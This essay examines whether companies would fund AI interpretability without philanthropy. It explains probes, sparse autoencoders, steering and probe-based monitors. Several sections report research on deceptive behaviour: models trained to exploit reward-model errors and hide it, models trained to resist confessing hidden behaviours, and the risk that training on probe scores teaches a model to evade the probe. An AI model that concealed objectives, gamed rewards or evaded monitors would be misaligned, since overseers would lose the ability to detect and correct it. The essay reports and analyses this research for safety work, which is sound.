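# Commercial incentives for AI interpretability and what they leave for philanthropy to fund

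## What does it mean to say that companies would fund interpretability anyway?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. AI companies, universities, nonprofits and startups all do this research. Investors and companies fund some of it, and philanthropists who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe fund some of the rest. On forums where these donors discuss their giving, people repeatedly question whether donations are needed, since companies have commercial reasons to understand their own products and might fund the research anyway. The answer may depend on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make advanced AI do what its developers intend.

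### Reading a model from the inside

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and turns the result back into text. The rules it follows came from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the outputs were good. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, and says such systems are "grown more than they are built". An engineer can print out every number in the model, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

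A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model registers that a request is harmful. She runs a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones through the model and records the activations at one layer, perhaps four thousand numbers per request. Then she fits a simple classifier, called a probe, which gives each of those numbers a weight so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. If the sum also separates requests she didn't use for fitting, the layer contains information about harmfulness that a weighted sum can extract. A probe takes little compute to run and can flag a request before the model writes anything. But it detects only the property she chose to look for, and it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

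A developer with no particular property in mind can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks activations into many components, each of which, researchers hope, carries one meaning. Single neurons are hard to interpret directly because most respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. A common SAE converts the list of activations *x* into a much longer list of components *f*, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds a copy *x̂* from those components. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ·Σ*f*. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises heavy use of components, which pushes each component to stand for a recurring pattern. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Anthropic used the method to find over 30 million such components, or features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion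 concepts or more.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a multiple of some direction to them. Anthropic's engineers did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, tries to reverse-engineer the internal parts of a network and how they interact. In Amodei's example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

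### Easy and hard worlds

How much anyone needs interpretability tools depends on what ordinary methods can do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, are already largely enough to align advanced AI. A catastrophic alignment failure is very unlikely, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and safety research is most useful for producing convincing evidence that alignment can't be solved.

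A simpler division is enough to discuss funding. In an *easy-alignment world*, ordinary training and testing suffice to make advanced AI do what its developers intend. In a *hard-alignment world* they fail, perhaps without visible signs. The optimistic scenario is an easy world, the pessimistic scenario is a hard one, and the intermediate scenario includes cases of both. Anthropic distinguished "medium-easy" cases, in which developers make a lot of progress by refining their existing training methods, from "medium-hard" cases, in which mechanistic interpretability looked to Anthropic like its most promising approach.

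Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might resemble optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test, including tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving, may be well aligned or may be playing along. Amodei says that asking a model whether it is deceitful is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Anthropic judged it nearly impossible to tell an aligned model from a deceptive one by other approaches, and "merely very difficult with interpretability". That was only a hope about a young research programme, from a company that had already staked a good deal on it, but it explains why safety-minded donors took an interest in the field.

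So a donor cannot look up which world this is. She has to put a probability on each.

### How donors count

Philanthropists usually compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, turns these into quantities. Importance ("scale") is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability ("solvability") is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much money and labour the problem already receives, because one more dollar is a larger proportional increase when the existing effort is smaller. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar. Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that staff at Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly known as Open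 Philanthropy, treat the criteria as stand-ins for expected cost-effectiveness where nobody can estimate it directly.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* counts attention from businesses and governments, as well as donors, when judging how neglected a problem is. It gives the example of cancer, which kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly a hundred times as much research money. 80,000 Hours recommends checking, among other things, whether markets would solve the problem unaided. It also warns that indirect effort can be overlooked. Few people spend money specifically on preventing ageing, but most progress on it probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. If product teams also advance AI safety indirectly, a count of safety grants would make interpretability look more neglected than it is.

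Displacement is the share of a grant that pays for work someone else would have funded anyway. *The fungibility question*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this with a wedding list. If great-aunt Sally has already bought the toaster, your toaster money goes elsewhere. In a real case from the same article, GiveWell estimated the chance that another large funder would step in to support a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. It put the chance at 65% in Togo and 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria. Largely for that reason, it rated the programme at about 11 times the value of cash transfers in Togo and about 30 times in Sokoto. When a reader asked about the percentages, a GiveWell staff member conceded that they are "necessarily subjective guesses".

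When a grant pays for work that a company would otherwise have funded, the grant's effect includes whatever the company does with the money it saves. A grant can also draw in other money. In *Revisiting leverage* (2018), GiveWell's new accounting made one deworming charity look twice as cost-effective as a plain count of all costs would, because the charity's spending pulled in government money and donated drugs that would otherwise have gone to less valuable uses. A donor who trains interpretability researchers might save companies money they would have spent on training, or might give them a reason to open a team.

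### The argument in premises

Put as strictly as it will go, the argument against philanthropic funding runs like this:

1. Interpretability helps companies to make better AI products, or to sell them to more customers.
2. Companies therefore pay for it, and pay for about as much as their products need.
3. In an easy-alignment world, the interpretability that products need is all the interpretability that anyone needs.
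4. So in an easy-alignment world a donor's dollar for interpretability adds little. Either it pays for work that a company would have funded, or it pays for work that nobody needed.

People in the field disagree about whether interpretability helps products. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission from academic researchers to the US government, claims that many ambitious applications cannot be built because nobody understands the mechanisms inside the models. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports that he often hears the opposite view, that interpretability has played no visible part in the great advances of recent years. He thinks this is unfair and lists cases where interpretability led to better models, beginning with an image classifier from 2013. He is much less confident about safety. When a 2025 update made ChatGPT alarmingly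 flattering to its users, OpenAI, as far as the public knows, found and fixed the fault without analyzing the model's internals. Goodfire, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, uses the same episode to argue for the tools it sells, because testing from the outside had missed the problem before release. Both readings fit the facts, since the first is about what interpretability has done so far and the second is about what it might do.

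Even if interpretability is useful, companies may not pay for it, so whether they do is also an empirical question. A company pays for research when it can keep enough of the benefit, which is hard when an insight improves everyone's understanding of neural networks. One commenter under *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that work with large but diffuse effects tends to lack incentives and often gets done as a labour of love. The post itself accepts that commercial usefulness draws AI companies to interpretability, and raises the worry that idealistic researchers are therefore helping these companies build more powerful systems sooner. So accepting the first two premises does not require concluding that donors can relax.

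The word "anyway" is also ambiguous. It refers to a world in which donors stayed out, which nobody can observe, and the fact that companies fund interpretability now is only indirect evidence about that world. Some of them may do so because their founders fear catastrophe. That motive hardly matters to a donor deciding about the next dollar, since the company's team is funded either way, but it matters for forecasting whether the money will last or whether less worried competitors will spend too. A donor can also make a project happen sooner. If a company would have started the same project three years later, funding it now gains three years. That time could matter because Amodei, who bets on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, fears that powerful AI may arrive first.

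The third premise is that an easy world needs nothing beyond what products need. For preventing catastrophic misalignment, this is nearly true by definition, since an easy world is one where ordinary training and testing are enough. Whether it holds more broadly depends on what a person values. Amodei expects that interpretability could help block tricks that extract dangerous knowledge from models, and could one day bear on whether AI systems are sentient. Someone who cares about those things may want more interpretability research than product teams supply, even if alignment is easy.

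The conclusion covers only easy worlds, so a donor needs to consider how likely those worlds are only when she acts on it. To decide against funding interpretability, she must also believe that the easy world is likely or that her dollar would do little in the hard one, because the value of her dollar is an average over both worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

### Product-facing and assurance work

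Much of the disagreement comes from using "interpretability" for two kinds of work. *Product-facing interpretability* has benefits that a developer or customer can see in a product, such as a probe that catches harmful requests more cheaply than a second model would, or a diagnosis of why a chatbot invents citations. *Assurance interpretability* is meant to establish that a model has no hidden dangerous aims, including when its outputs look fine. If this work succeeds and finds no such aims, the product behaves as it did before.

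In 2023, Anthropic made a related distinction between "alignment capabilities", meaning new methods for training models to behave well, which it described as often economically valuable, and "alignment science", which checks whether those methods worked. It put mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Two years later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. Both positions make sense if the field contains both kinds of work. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly promotes interpretability as a way to widen AI adoption, but also asks the US government to list it among the research priorities that industry is unlikely to take up because they lack an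 immediate commercial return.

The argument that companies would fund interpretability anyway might therefore hold for product-facing work but fail for assurance. A company can see whether a fault has gone away and can charge for the improvement. It has less reason to pay for evidence that a model which already passes its tests isn't just feigning good behavior, at least until something goes wrong. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when the tests stop working. A firm under quarterly pressure could easily do the testing and put off the interpretability work.

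Commercial interpretability work can also contribute to assurance, though. A sparse autoencoder that a company trains to debug a chatbot can also be used to look for concealed aims, and people who learn interpretability on commercial problems can apply those skills to assurance. If enough of the tools and skills carry over, companies would fund a fair part of assurance without intending to, unless the hard cases need methods that no product requires.

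## Does looking inside a model help developers find and fix its faults?

The argument that companies would fund interpretability without philanthropy begins with the claim that it helps them make better products. Debugging should be the easiest place to check that claim, since every developer has models with faults and wants to fix them.

Developers usually look for faults by testing outputs. They write prompts, collect the model's answers and have a person or a second model grade them. Researchers call this black-box testing because it requires no view of the model's internals. It is cheap, and it measures what customers will see. But it finds only the faults that somebody thought to write prompts for, and a bad grade reveals little about the cause.

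To debug a model from the inside, a developer usually starts by running the same prompts through a healthy version and a faulty one and recording the activations of both. She breaks the difference into SAE components, or averages it into a single direction. Many components will differ for reasons unrelated to the fault, so she tests each candidate by steering with it. If adding a component to the healthy model produces the fault, and subtracting it from the faulty model removes the fault, the component helps cause it. She can then look up which training examples activate the component, and drop them or change the training so that the model doesn't learn from them. This takes more work than running prompts, so it is only worthwhile if it catches something that prompts miss or leads to a better repair.

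### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. When they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on bad car advice and asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank.

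To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million components on GPT-4o's activations and compared the activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They kept about 1,000 components whose activations had risen, steered the model with each, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They named the strongest one "toxic persona", because the texts that activate it most are mainly the words of morally dubious characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed the malice. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the villains more likely, since a villain would give such advice, and this makes the villains' other behaviour more likely too.

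Output tests alone had already shown that these models misbehave, but the internal analysis revealed warning signs at lower shares of bad training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona component was substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

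It's hard to say how useful that warning is. The model trained on 5% bad examples may have been harmless, in which case the component was a sign of risky training data rather than a bad model. The component was also more active in a model that OpenAI had trained to cheat on coding problems, which also scored 0% on the 44 prompts. But other output tests, aimed at deception and at sabotage of oversight, did detect that model's faults. A developer who ran those tests would have found the faults without an SAE, but using the SAE didn't require guessing in advance which faults to test for.

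The repair needed no interpretability at all. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score down to 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because they already knew the fault, a grading model could easily spot it and the fine-tuning was brief. GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same model, but the general mechanism has independent support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several research groups that found similar persona directions by other methods. It also finds the directions in a model before any misaligned version of that model exists, using random directions as a control. This suggests that the misaligned persona was already in the model and fine-tuning brought it out.

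### Persona vectors

If the unwanted characters are present from the start, a developer can look for them in advance. Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a way to do this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the recipe. The developer writes a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. An automated pipeline collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

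*v* = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

A developer can then track how far the model's activations drift along *v* while it runs, or subtract *v* to suppress the trait. She can score training examples by how far they lie along *v* and flag those most likely to teach the trait. Counterintuitively, she can also add *v* during fine-tuning, a method called preventative steering. Because the activations already carry the trait, there is little pressure on the weights to change to produce it. When she removes *v* afterward, the trait should disappear too.

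Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), working outside Anthropic, tested preventative steering on Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all open models, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the models on data full of sycophancy or of hallucination, the confident invention of facts, which raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering at full strength cut sycophancy to 28% on Llama, but only to 60% and 76% on the Qwen models. Hallucination stayed between 70% and 95%. The models' general knowledge declined little, the advantage Chen and a colleague had claimed for the method.

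Steering against hallucination also unintentionally made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Tang and colleagues ran HarmBench, a public set of such requests, and the share that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% on Llama, from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% on the larger one. Most of that drop came at settings where the hallucination score was still above 96%. The steering may have only reversed damage from the fine-tuning, which had made the models refuse less often. On Llama, however, steering against sycophancy raised the HarmBench success rate from 8% to 12%. Every figure comes from a single run, so the small shifts may be noise, but the large ones show that a vector extracted for one trait can change another.

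*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies persona vectors to open models and finds that traits can't all be adjusted independently. Trained models express some traits readily, other traits resist steering, and two steered traits can interfere with each other. So a developer who uses persona vectors still has to test the model's outputs, and has to run more tests.

### Reading the training data first

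Most chat models go through preference training late in development. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, marks one in each pair as preferred, and trains the model to favour answers like it. If the preferred answers happen to contain more bold type or flattery, the model may learn to use more of them too. In June 2026 Goodfire published a method for identifying such lessons in the data before training.

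Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied it to Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs from the nonprofit Ai2, using mostly Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both answers of each pair through the model and an SAE, and grouped the components that tend to activate together. For each pair *i* and component group *m* they computed a score *u*. A component counts +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the average over the group. They also sorted the pairs by topic. The lesson that topic *k* teaches about group *m* is then

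Δ(*k*, *m*) = mean of *u* inside topic *k* − mean of *u* outside it

Subtracting the outside mean removes patterns found across the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer. A large positive Δ predicts that training will push the model towards that concept.

When Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model, their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the component groups changed (R² = 0.9). A finer analysis, which begins from particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. They used SAE components to measure both the prediction and the outcome, so the 90% figure doesn't by itself show that a user would notice any change.

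Separate tests found some faults that users would notice. Preference training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's own write-up, *Predictive Data Debugging*, traces this to pairs in which the preferred answer complies with a dangerous request presented as fiction. After training, the model also praised users for nonsensical physics, invented web links when people asked for help on sensitive subjects, and enthusiastically wrote fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

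HarmBench and similar tests, which careful developers run anyway, would have caught the loss of safeguards. The internal analysis added a list of the pairs responsible, and it found an odd lesson about fish that nobody would have written a test for. A developer could also have a language model read the dataset and point out strange lessons, and it might well have flagged the one about fish too. Goodfire argues that a language model has to guess what training will teach, whereas its own method measures this directly. That may be right, but the write-up doesn't test the two methods against each other.

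Fixing the faults was harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues had most success with reward shaping, which subtracts λ*s* from the training reward, where *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

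It did better than inoculation prompting, a rival method that needs no access to the model's internals. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction, and then removes the instruction after training. This worked on traits that Goodfire had planted, including a habit of bringing up goblins, but did not consistently improve safeguards. Steering during training also did poorly on safeguards until Bhalla and colleagues applied it to the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones.

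Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four narrower faults, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. To reduce the fan fiction, they simply used text search to find and delete training examples. The model still learned the habit, probably because an earlier training stage contained many more such stories.

Ai2 (2026) published an approving account of the project in September that quotes Goodfire's researchers. It describes Goodfire's experiments but does not repeat them, so the results remain the company's claims, though outsiders could check them because Ai2's data, checkpoints and training recipes are public. Ai2 does not mention changing or holding back any model because of what Goodfire found. Such a decision would be better evidence of commercial value than praise. *From Data to Behavior*, a paper on the same problem by researchers outside Goodfire, describes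 a lightweight method that averages a model's internal representations of candidate training data and injects the average into the model before fine-tuning, to expose unwanted biases.

### Internal signals as a reward

Goodfire has also used signals from inside a model to train it. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and strengthens whatever produced the high scores, so it needs a score that is easy to compute. A computer can often check answers in mathematics or programming, but penalising hallucinations requires looking up every claim.

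In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire studied Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with access to web search, mark the false claims in Gemma's long answers, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce the marks. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes score the attempt, and those scores are the rewards used to train Gemma. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Goodfire estimates that using Gemini to compute them would have cost about $344,000.

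Goodfire says in its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it halved one model's hallucinations through training informed by interpretability. Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction, but the trained model on its own accounts for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the model more careful in what follows, and 13 come from the errors that the corrections fix. A customer gets those 48 points only by running the probes alongside the model, and the full figure also requires the probes to pick the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without this training, Gemma reached a reduction of roughly 31% with the probes attached and its corrections inserted.

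The probes beat a cheap black-box alternative, in which Prasad and colleagues had Gemma grade its own corrections in words. When each method was used to choose from 256 candidates, the probes' choices were correct more often, by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations evidently held information about its mistakes that was missing from its written grades. Because the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, their advantage over Gemini is price.

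The team checked that the trained model hadn't simply become more cautious. It made about 63 factual claims per answer, the same as before, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But Gemini graded the final results with much the same procedure that had labelled the training data, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could go unnoticed, although the researchers also audited the labels by hand. In use, the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those. Training on a probe's score can also teach a model to evade the probe, and some researchers think this risk rules the practice out. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model and found no such evasion, though they say more training might produce it. Goodfire ran all of these experiments, so these results are also company claims until someone outside the company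 repeats them.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these cases the developer already knew the fault or could recognise it on sight. A model that conceals its aims is harder to diagnose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, failed.

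This result is clearer evidence for the value of access than for the value of interpretability. The winning teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and one of them was not allowed to use SAEs and won by searching the data.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and that combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%. The single agent tended to fixate on its early guesses.

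One puzzle can't settle which tools work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, built 56 puzzles. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They varied how they implanted each behaviour and how hard they trained the model not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

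The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second model generated many varied inputs. One had the target model continue a plain document (58.0%), another had it write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), and the third forced the opening words of its reply (51.6%). Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering the target towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

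Interpretability tools help in some individual cases, but black-box tools can help more. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator detected in one of 16 attempts by chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model cheated on coding tests. The SAE found the right clue, a component for the format of programming-competition problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might use such clues better, but it would probably also get more out of the black-box tools.

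Developers can also uncover hidden aims by training a model to report its own objectives, as *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes. This requires no access to activations and, unlike a probe, can reveal what the objective is.

AuditBench probably overrates some tools and underrates others because its faults are artificial. Narrow fine-tuning leaves concentrated traces in a model, which may make a planted fault easier to find than one that grew up gradually in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among clinical models with planted racial or gender biases, the more often a model put its bias into words, the more often a black-box audit uncovered it (correlation 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether gains on planted faults from tools that look inside a model carry over to natural faults.

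For a developer choosing what to buy today, the AuditBench results favour better prompting. But on the models that concealed best, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Of the models in the benchmark, these are the closest to what developers would face if alignment turns out to be hard.

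### Learning from scientific models

Some customers want to look inside a model even when it has no faults to fix. A neural network trained on biological data may predict a disease better than any specialist can, and the researchers who built it want to know which patterns in the data it relies on. As in debugging, they find the internal components that drive the predictions and work out what each one responds to. They then set aside what biologists already know and treat the rest as hypotheses to test.

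Goodfire's main example is a model from the company Prima Mente. The model was trained on epigenetic data, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Goodfire says it identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining the model, and calls this the first major natural-science finding to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's founders, gives a plainer account, in which the model based its predictions on the length of cell-free DNA fragments, scraps of DNA that circulate in the blood, and this suggested a new direction for research.

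The fragment-length finding suggests a direction for research but does not yet amount to a diagnostic test. Fragment length might reflect the disease, or something incidental, such as how a clinic handled its samples. Either answer would be useful to Prima Mente, since a model that relies on sample handling will fail at hospitals that handle samples differently. Developers could have found the same dependence without looking inside the model, by changing the fragment lengths in the input and checking whether the prediction changed, but only if someone had already suspected that fragment length mattered.

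Goodfire also names the Arc Institute, the research organisation that developed the DNA model Evo 2, as a partner. In a DNA model, researchers would use the method to look first for components that match known landmarks, such as the boundaries of genes, and then for components that match no known feature. As a precedent, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper in which he and his colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

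This demand has little to do with alignment. A model that predicts Alzheimer's from blood samples has no user to deceive, and its owners want to learn from it because they already trust its predictions. They would pay for that whether alignment turned out to be easy or hard. But the work they fund doesn't give researchers practice at catching a model that hides something. Prima Mente can also check a proposed biomarker against blood from new patients, whereas an auditor who reports that a chatbot has no hidden aims has no comparable way to check.

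## Are internal monitoring and steering better or cheaper than the alternatives?

A developer debugs a model a few times, but a monitor has to check every customer request, so its running cost matters much more. Companies can already monitor without interpretability by prompting a second language model to judge each request or answer, or by fine-tuning a small model for that job. They can also change a model's behaviour without steering, by rewriting its instructions or fine-tuning it. A company with no particular worry about catastrophe will choose an internal method only if it is cheaper or works better than these alternatives.

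### What a probe does and why it costs little

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and every layer produces a list of activations for each token. A linear probe becomes a monitor once the developer sets a threshold *τ* for its weighted sum, where *a* is an activation and *w* its weight:

flag if *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ > *τ*

The developer fits the weights to labelled examples and then chooses the threshold *τ* using held-out examples. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also disturbs more innocent users. She also needs a rule for combining the scores of all the tokens in a request. Averaging them is the obvious choice, but it works badly on long requests.

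The probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations the model already has to compute to answer. If a layer has 4,000 activations per token, the probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token. A model with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications per token, and running a second model of that size would add another ten billion.

That comparison leaves out labelling and training, which the developer has to repeat for each new model because the same activation means different things in different models. It also assumes access to the activations. A business that uses a model only through its provider's interface can't attach a probe, so it has to buy monitoring from the provider or the model's host. A prompted second model doesn't need the activations, so it can check text from any source.

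### Probes on Gemini

The most detailed public comparison comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because security engineers and attackers often ask similar questions. For comparison, they prompted three Gemini models (Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, from smallest to largest) to classify the same requests.

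A probe that averaged its scores worked tolerably well on short requests. But when a harmful request was combined with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, it missed 99% of the attacks because the harmless code pulled the average down. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a design that scores every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest score, so a short harmful passage counts however much text surrounds it.

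| Monitor | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
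| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The weighted error combines these mistakes with several others. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because they almost never want to block an ordinary user and because attackers are rare.

On this measure, Flash and Pro did slightly better than the selected probe, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result. Elsewhere Kramár and colleagues call the performance "comparable", which is fairer. Compared with Flash, the probe missed as many short attacks, fewer long ones, and about twice as many that developed over several turns. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

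The probe and the language model work better together in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When Flash handled about 8% of requests, the error was lower than for either monitor alone. Another cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash and made fewer errors. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the best methods may not hold up, but the difference in cost is far too large to be noise.

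Building the probe took more effort than running it. Training directly on long prompts gave good results but raised the training cost 22-fold, so Kramár and colleagues looked for designs that could learn from short prompts alone. They did part of the search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe. If software can do much of this tuning, companies won't need many specialists for it.

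Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini products. That is better evidence of commercial value than a good test score, because Google has to deal with users annoyed by false alarms.

### Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

Anthropic had a monitor that worked but cost too much. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to avoid most of that added cost. They trained several kinds of classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of various sizes.

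Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer did better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier that added 25% to the computation, while adding only one layer's worth. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so they could give only illustrative figures for the added computation, 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. The ranking by computation hardly depends on the exact figures, since one layer of a large model needs less computation than a separate model a quarter of its size.

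They also tested cascades, in which the second stage runs only on requests that the first stage passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the full model and passes on 5% of harmless requests, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the full model on all of them (0.1% for the probe plus 5% for the full model). The best first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing accuracy. Sometimes the cascade was slightly more accurate than the expensive classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so a harmless request that would trigger one often doesn't trigger the other.

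*Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a similar result using a different method. A language model also scored the requests about which the probe was least certain, and the monitor averaged the two scores. This combination beat the probe or the language model alone at every computing budget tested. Adding even a small language model that performed worse than the probe improved the result.

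In 2026 Anthropic researchers followed up with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which combines probes with separate classifiers in a cascade. They report that it uses one-fortieth of the computation of their baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth confirms that Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

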